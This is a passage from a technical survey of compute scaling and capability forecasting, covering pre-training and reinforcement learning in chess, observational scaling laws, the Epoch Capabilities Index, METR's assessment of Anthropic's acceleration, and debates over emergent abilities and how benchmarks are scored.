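The graph and biography experiments leave out reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of developers' compute. Shen and colleagues used chess to study how pre-training affects it, since a program can check every move. They trained models in three stages:

1. In pre-training, the models learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, and the longest runs used about 52 billion tokens.
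2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move.
3. In reinforcement learning, they attempted puzzles and received a reward only if every move in the solution was correct.

The researchers removed from the pre-training data every game that passed through a puzzle position, so the models could not remember the solutions.

Before reinforcement learning, they compared models of different sizes at 11 fixed compute budgets. The size with the lowest loss on human games was close to the best size for solving puzzles. In chess, the best split between parameters and tokens was therefore about the same for prediction and reasoning, whereas Roberts and colleagues found that the best split differed between facts and code.

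They then ran reinforcement learning on 36 pre-trained models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and fitted the law

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20).

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pre-training loss and C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score after 10²⁰ FLOPs of reinforcement learning, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute.

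Pre-training loss explained 98 per cent of the variation in the final score, f, but only 70 per cent of the variation in scores before reinforcement learning. The 98 per cent slightly overstates the fit, because some of the scores at 10²⁰ FLOPs are extrapolations. Given the batch size and the maximum answer length, the models with 20 million parameters can't have used more than about 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

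More pre-training tokens also increased the gains from reinforcement learning. When the researchers refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to g, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. For example, if a model pre-trained on a billion tokens gains 5 points from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, the same model pre-trained on 10 billion would gain nearly 7.

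This effect may not hold over a wider range. Scores in reinforcement learning tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, so the models with more pre-training may just have been on a steeper part of it. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models improved slowly because they had little left to gain.

The law predicted the scores of left-out runs with a typical error of 1.9 points. When the researchers left out every run at 680 million parameters, the error on those runs was 4.8 points, which better indicates how well the law extrapolates to larger models.

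### Dividing compute between the two stages

Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token than pre-training. Shen and colleagues count 10N FLOPs for each token in the prompts and the model's attempts: 2N to generate the attempts, 2N to run a reference copy that keeps the model from changing too much, and 6N to train on them.

For the model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute given to reinforcement learning in the best runs rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. The fitted law gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20 per cent at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to 28 per cent where the 680-million-parameter model does. At small budgets, the model is too weak to benefit much from reinforcement learning. At larger budgets, extra pre-training lowers the loss less and less, so adding compute to reinforcement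 learning improves the results more. The scores change little near the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

These shares apply to pass@1. Reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16 except in the smallest model, so a developer who can check many attempts automatically would have reason to devote more to pre-training than these shares suggest.

To check whether the results hold outside chess, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with about a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them from a collection of mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, checkpoints with lower pre-training loss reached higher final scores, and those pre-trained on more tokens improved faster.

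This is the best evidence among these experiments that a result from an artificial world carries over to text, though it covers only part of the chess findings. All the checkpoints come from one model size and one main training run, so the experiment can't separate the effects of tokens, loss and total compute. It also reports only pass@1, so it doesn't test the split between pass@1 and pass@16. The percentages for dividing compute are even less certain to apply to language models, because chess has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and requires no general knowledge.

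### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, pre-training limits what the finished model can do. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

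Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue, Chen and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), such a ceiling might exist because a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If training allows 8 attempts per problem and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.08 per cent. If better pre-training raises the chance for each attempt to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success rises to 7.7 per cent. Pre-training can therefore make a problem learnable long before the model solves it reliably.

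On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already tended to play. On hard ones, it often lifted a correct move with a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also reinforced many wrong moves. The rise of these unlikely correct moves is only weak evidence of new abilities, since a model that plays a move 4 per cent of the time will find it within 16 attempts about half the time. Such a move can seem new when the model is scored on a single attempt (pass@1), even if the model could already find it when given 16 (pass@16).

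Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that require a model to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle problems with more numbers than those in training, and expressions with structures they had not seen before. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on problems made of two linked parts raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion.

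But reinforcement learning may teach a model to combine skills only if the model has already seen simple combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it helped a model with chains of three to five algebra problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Being able to do each part separately was not enough. A 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues had found that separate skills were enough, so the requirement probably depends on the task. In *OMEGA* (2025), mathematical skills that improved separately usually failed to combine, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

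In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied pre-training itself, using artificial problems whose content they controlled. Reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new kind of context only if pre-training had included examples of that context, though a few were enough. This suggests that a larger pre-training set helps partly because it is more likely to contain such examples, which a developer could also add deliberately at much lower cost.

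## Comparing released models, and testing forecasts on later ones

Released models are far larger than the ones trained in artificial worlds, and they were trained on real text. Researchers can collect the benchmark scores of many public models, estimate each model's pre-training compute C, and look for a pattern between compute and scores. This requires no new training, and it covers training runs that no outside researcher could afford to repeat.

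Two released models almost never differ in compute alone. They usually also differ in design, training text, post-training and release date. A curve fitted to their scores shows how scores have varied with compute across models, which may not match how extra compute would change any one model's score.

Random errors in the estimates of C also spread the models out horizontally, which makes the trend look flatter than it is. If the true values of log₁₀ C have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly a factor of three in C, a straight line fitted to the data will have a slope about a fifth too small.

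### Two early studies

In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI published an early test of this approach, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* He gathered results for eleven model architectures, covering five orders of magnitude in compute, and checked how well a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the scores of models with ten times the compute. The forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard. Forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by about 18 points, which was still better than chance. The average was easier to predict than individual tasks, as in Gadre and colleagues' forecasts within one recipe.

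Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto tried to allow for differences between model families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also from 2024. They took about 100 public models and compressed their benchmark scores into a few numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the scores vary most. In their scheme, each family turns compute into general capability at its own rate:

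S = θ × log C + ν

S is the capability measure, and θ and ν are constants that differ between model families. The score on another task is a sigmoid function of S. The researchers used this relation to predict the scores of strong models from those of weaker ones, including GPT-4's performance on tasks where a model acts as an agent.

The scheme works well for comparing models that already exist. It is less useful to a developer with a new recipe, because a family's θ and ν are unknown until some of its models have scores.

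### The best score for a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a score a developer can reach if it spends C FLOPs on pre-training and then applies the post-training that is usual at the time. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025, and tested another 2,400 themselves. Most are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models, and they assigned each version its base model's C.

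The average score of so many models is a poor estimate of what is possible, because many of them perform badly. The best score is also unreliable, because it rises with the number of models people try and can come from a model trained on the test questions. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 per cent on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8 per cent.

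Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the 98th percentile, the score that 98 per cent of models with a given C fail to beat. They assumed that it follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. They fitted the curve using the pinball loss, where a model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss and a model one point below adds only 0.02. As a result, about 2 per cent of the models lie above the fitted curve.

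The table gives their estimates for a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, about a fortieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The last column describes how well curves fitted to earlier models also fit later ones.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | 98th percentile at 10²⁴ FLOPs | On later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | obeying instructions about form | 83% | some drift at first |
| BBH | mixed reasoning tasks | 70% | stable |
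| MMLU-Pro | exam questions with up to ten options | 56% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition problems | 54% | kept rising |
| MuSR | deduction from long stories | 54% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | stable |

The leaderboard's evidence about compute comes from a few dozen pre-training runs, most of them by Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral. Only 26 base models appear at least ten times in any of its four periods, and versions of Llama 3 8B account for more than 600 entries. Those versions show how much post-training can vary, but they add only one value of C.

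### Testing the curve on later models

To see whether the relation lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into a period up to June 2024 and the three quarters from then until March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the error stayed within 2 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure refers to the coverage error, which is the difference between 98 per cent and the share of newer models that fall on or below the old curve. It does not measure how close the predicted scores were to the actual ones. A coverage error within 2 per cent means that between 96 and 100 per cent of the newer models fell on or below the curve. A curve that is much too high can meet this standard. For example, a flat line at a perfect score would have 100 per cent of models on or below it, giving a coverage error of exactly 2 per cent.

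The pinball loss is a fairer test, since it also penalises a curve for being too high. The sigmoid's loss on the next period, averaged over all six benchmarks, was 21 per cent lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Its average coverage error was 2.2 per cent, against 3.6 for the flat line. So compute helps to predict the best attainable score, but the improvement is modest.

The test also covers only the next period, and only amounts of compute found in both periods. It shows that the relation between compute and scores was fairly steady over a few months, but not how well the curve extends to larger models. The 2,400 additional models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026, provided a longer check. The leaderboard curves still lay above nearly all the best new scores, except in mathematics.

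In a separate fit that uses parameter count and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98th-percentile score on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Training a model of that size on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOPs. The table's 54 per cent for MATH Level 5 comes from a fit that ignores release dates, so it is probably well below what a developer could now reach with the same compute.

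Scores on MATH Level 5 rose mostly at the high end of the compute range and little at the low end. This fits the result for 13-billion-parameter models, which developers now train on so much text that they count as high-compute models in this sample. It also suggests that the new methods need a sufficiently strong base model, although the developers of the stronger base models may simply have put more effort into mathematics.

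Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with the strongest models that have compute estimates in public data, including closed models. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute. They found no gain from extra compute on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME competition, so knowing only C would not have helped forecast the mathematics scores. However, the sample was small, and MATH Level 5 is now easy for models like these.

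### Base models and post-trained models

Zhang and colleagues found that official base models on the leaderboard trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. The best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training better than it predicts the raw scores of base models.

Part of this contrast is probably statistical. A base model has one score, while the post-trained estimate at the same compute draws on the best of dozens or hundreds of versions, and the best scores in a large group vary less than a single score. The researchers also required b to be zero or more, so the fitted curve can't fall. A plausible non-statistical cause is that a base model may fail a test because it doesn't follow the expected format, a problem that a little post-training removes.

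Base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, however much compute the base models had used. On MuSR, larger base models did no better than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models did clearly better, so comparing base models alone would have missed the effect of size.

### How other changes bias the slope

Release date causes the most trouble, because methods improve from year to year. Suppose that a score depends on compute and on the date t, in years:

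score = a + b × log₁₀ C + g × t

Here b is the gain from ten times the compute, and g is the yearly gain from better methods at the same compute. If a researcher fits a line to compute alone, the expected slope is b + g × m, where m is the average change in release date, in years, for each tenfold increase in compute.

For the largest language models, whose compute grows fivefold a year, m is about 1.4 years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a year of better methods has the same effect as a 2.8-fold increase in compute, so g is about 0.45 × b. The fitted slope is then about 1.65 × b, and better methods account for about two fifths of the apparent effect of compute.

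Whether that matters depends on the forecast. Someone can use the steeper fitted slope to forecast what the largest models will score in 17 months, when they will have ten times the compute, as long as methods keep improving at the same pace. A developer who wants to know how much ten times the compute would raise scores today should use b, because the fitted slope would greatly overestimate the gain.

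The bias reverses when newer models use less compute than older ones, as recent open-weight models do. The scores in the next table come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on one scale.

| Model | Release | Pre-training compute (FLOPs) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
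| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |

The model with by far the most compute has the lowest score, and the scores rise in order of release. A line fitted to these five models would suggest that more compute lowers scores. Within a single family, however, scores rise with compute, as expected. Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version scores 114 on the same index, compared with 98 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

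Correcting for date isn't simple either, because the value of better methods depends on scale. The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations from small models, one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other published results added less than a further tenfold. Most of the remainder came from the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. If methods help large models more than small ones, a single yearly correction will overcorrect for small models and undercorrect for large ones.

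Both studies measured loss on text. The yearly gain in reasoning at fixed compute could be quite different, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that in mathematics it has been much larger.

Training aimed at a test raises scores, as better methods do, but the gains are weaker evidence of general ability. Developers can do this without cheating, by training models on material that resembles a popular benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions or worked word problems. Newer models have generally seen more of this material. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt studied the practice in their 2024 paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At the same pre-training compute, newer base models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task material before testing them, most of the newer models'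 advantage disappeared.

This practice makes compute look more useful than it is when the newer models in a sample are also larger, and less useful when newer small models catch up with older large ones. Fine-tuning every model on the same material removes much of the bias, but it takes more work than looking up published scores.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can bias the slope in either direction. The curve flattens if even small models can memorise the answers, because scores then approach the ceiling at every size, and it gets steeper if only large models can memorise them. Estimates of the 98th percentile are fairly vulnerable to contamination, since contaminated models tend to end up in the top 2 per cent. On an older version of the leaderboard, which included GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues found that extra compute had almost stopped improving scores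 on every test except MMLU. They suspect that the tests had become too easy or that contamination was severe.

They also tested 90 models for signs that contamination had raised scores on the AIME 2025 competition. MATH-500 is older than all of these models, but the AIME questions appeared only in February 2025, so only later models could have trained on them. If contamination had raised the later models' AIME scores, those scores would be higher than their MATH-500 scores predict. They were slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and the test can't rule out a modest effect. Even a real difference wouldn't prove contamination, because later models also had more reinforcement learning on competition problems.

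### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for as long as models get some of its questions right and others wrong. To follow progress over several years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how such a scale works for an index of mathematics tests. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

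1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))),

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all these values together. Two models can then get comparable scores even if they took different tests, as long as other models link the tests.

Epoch AI fits its trend lines only to models that set a record when they came out. The record among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the overall record has risen by 14 points a year. The two lines are fitted to 10 and 13 models, respectively. An Epoch AI analysis that extended the data back to 2021 found similar rates, 8 and 15 points a year. It put the change in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public,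 so the date of the acceleration is less well established than its size.

Epoch AI also found the acceleration in two of the three other measures it examined, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared their forecasts for the next six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across these three measures, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

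The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, although the data included only about a year of models from before the change. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming. A program can check answers in both, so both suit reinforcement learning. Reasoning on questions with no checkable answer may therefore have improved less.

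Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year both before and after the change. Dividing the index's growth by the growth in compute gives about 9 points for each tenfold increase before reasoning models and 20 points afterwards. Neither figure is the causal effect of compute, but a forecast based on the first would have been much too low. If the older trend had continued, the record would have reached about 144 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The 19-point difference is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out two years apart.

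Comparisons between single models can be worse still. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it very likely used less training compute.

Epoch AI doesn't attribute the change to one cause. Over the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out long reasoning and used more computation on each answer. C includes none of these, and even a measure of training compute that includes post-training would leave out the computation used to answer.

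### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these comparisons rely on outsiders' estimates of compute. In the autumn of 2026, METR was able to look at Anthropic's own records. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the material Anthropic supplied included measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, and scores for unreleased models.

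METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

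Epoch AI's public scores show a similar change. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But the second rate drops to 19 points a year if the comparison runs to late July, when Claude Opus 5 came out and scored slightly below Fable 5.

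*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in progress. Anthropic's training compute may still have grown quickly throughout, and that growth may account for much of the progress in both periods.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate or the finding on compute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR saw figures that other researchers have to guess, so its conclusion on compute is better founded than any outside estimate.

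Others dispute the explanation more than the measurement. After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of posts, that the industry's acceleration in 2024 had been OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

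Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to a different kind of computation, the experiments that researchers run to find better methods. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. In that case labour accounts for 55 per cent of the combined growth, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent. Tadepalli's own conclusion is that AI's share falls below half. His argument doesn't conflict with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without training its final models on more FLOPs.

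Under any of these explanations, a forecast based on pre-training compute alone would have missed the acceleration, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, AI assistance or the number of experiments behind a training recipe. The ECI and METR results are therefore a reason to treat the relation between pre-training compute and reasoning scores as specific to one generation of methods, and to refit it when the methods change.

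Compute might still determine the rate of progress over longer periods, if developers need it to discover better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model spending on compute as also producing better algorithms. Compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. If they are right, slower growth in compute would also slow the improvement in algorithms, and extrapolations that assume steady algorithmic progress would be too optimistic. Anthropic's recent acceleration is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality if compute includes only training runs, but much easier if it also includes the experiments that Tadepalli describes.

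## Scores that jump, fall or show no trend, and the limits of extrapolation

Forecasts for later models often fail because developers change their methods, but a trend can also stop holding when the methods stay the same. On some tasks, scores stay at chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise abruptly. On others, scores fall or show no trend as models grow. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models rather than from the way people score them.

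### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples from published results, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
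| Gaining from written steps on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that a flat trend can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test when given one example. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM still read text in only one direction, but it used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and beat chance.

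These thresholds can change, and Wei, Tay and colleagues expected better training data to lower them. The published curves also have few points. GPT-3's two largest versions differ about 13-fold in compute, so a score that rose steadily between them would look like a jump.

### Can the scoring rule create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from harsh scoring. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with the same probability, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power:

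| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

If each question takes ten independent steps, all of which must be correct, a test of 100 questions will probably not detect an improvement in a model's accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.60. At 0.60, the model still has a 55 per cent chance of getting every question wrong. A later improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the expected score from 11 to 60 per cent.

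Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo combine this with a power law for the loss on each token, as Hu, Liu and colleagues also did for PassUntil. With N parameters and constants c and a, the chance of getting L tokens right is then

e^(−L(c/N)^a).

To keep the same score on an answer ten times as long, a model therefore needs 10^(1/a) times as many parameters. With an illustrative value of a = 0.5, it needs 100 times as many. Under this law, a model must be much larger to start getting long answers right than short ones, even though accuracy on each token improves gradually with size.

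They tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct answers rose sharply with size. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on fully correct answers.

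They also examined a list of emergent abilities that one of the 2022 paper's authors compiled from BIG-Bench. More than 92 per cent appeared under either exact match with the target text or a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit unless the right option has the highest probability. Both are common ways to score BIG-Bench tasks, so the percentage alone overstates their role. A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. The models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of the options.

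The researchers also produced a jump on purpose, through their choice of score. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved gradually as they grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

This is good evidence that scoring can create a jump, but not that it creates all of them, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo don't claim that it does. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the argument had not disproved emergence. Wei, Tay and colleagues had considered the same explanation in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell while the ordinary scores were still near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because they couldn't use it to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise.

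The choice of score also depends on what people need. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so a sharp rise in fully correct answers matters even if accuracy per digit rises smoothly.

### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for thresholds in pre-training loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, each to the end of its own learning-rate schedule.

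Models with the same loss had about the same scores on all twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two similar tests in Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

A threshold in the loss can correspond to many different model sizes. The Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants gives a rough illustration, although it describes different training text. Each of these models would reach a loss of 2.2:

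| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 110 billion | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ |

If every model in a family is trained on 110 billion tokens, an ability can seem to require 6 billion parameters. A model a quarter of that size can have the same ability if it is trained on enough text. Du and colleagues give the example of the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA, which was smaller than GPT-3 but beat it on MMLU with less compute because it was trained on more and better-filtered text.

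To answer the argument about harsh scoring, they rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with the Brier score and with the probability given to the right option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. The early improvement therefore came from models giving wrong answers with less confidence, without getting better at identifying the right ones.

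This is a strong reply for those two tests. But Du and colleagues did not try a smoother score on GSM8K, where one mistake is more likely to spoil the answer because solutions take several steps. The threshold on MMLU could also come partly from models learning to answer with a letter, which Bhagia and colleagues saw only in models with several billion parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since RACE, a reading test with a similar format, showed no threshold.

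Another developer can't use the 2.2 threshold, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Developers would have to find the threshold again for each training recipe, and could do so only after some model had crossed it.

### Identical runs with different outcomes

Most studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

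At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one particular size.

A made-up example shows how this affects an ordinary scaling study. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the first success at the smallest size, 32 per cent at the middle size and 9 per cent at the largest. Researchers who repeated this study would each report a sudden jump, but not all at the same size.

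Zhao, Qin and colleagues found the same two groups of runs when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so scoring by accuracy didn't cause the split. No model with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers. Some runs succeeded at three layers, but it took considerably more layers for most runs to succeed.

Their evidence from real language models is weaker. Repeating a full pre-training run 80 times would cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring almost zero and the other 25 per cent or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better.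 The models near zero had failed to answer in the required format, so this experiment is better evidence about learning a format than about reasoning.

Nobody knows whether full-size pre-training runs split in this way, because developers rarely repeat them. But they might, which is a good reason to repeat the small runs used to make a forecast, as van Adrichem and colleagues did for GSM8K.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

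Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced by following the score through each stage of its calculation. The program first computes the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option. It then divides this by the total probability of all the options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

Take a question with two options and three models of increasing size:

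| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the wrong option | Share of the right option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | right |
| Medium | 2% | 3% | 40% | wrong |
| Large | 4% | 3% | 57% | right |

The probability of the right option doubles at each step, but the answer still goes from right to wrong and back because it also depends on the probability of the wrong option. The trend for the right option alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the answer will be right.

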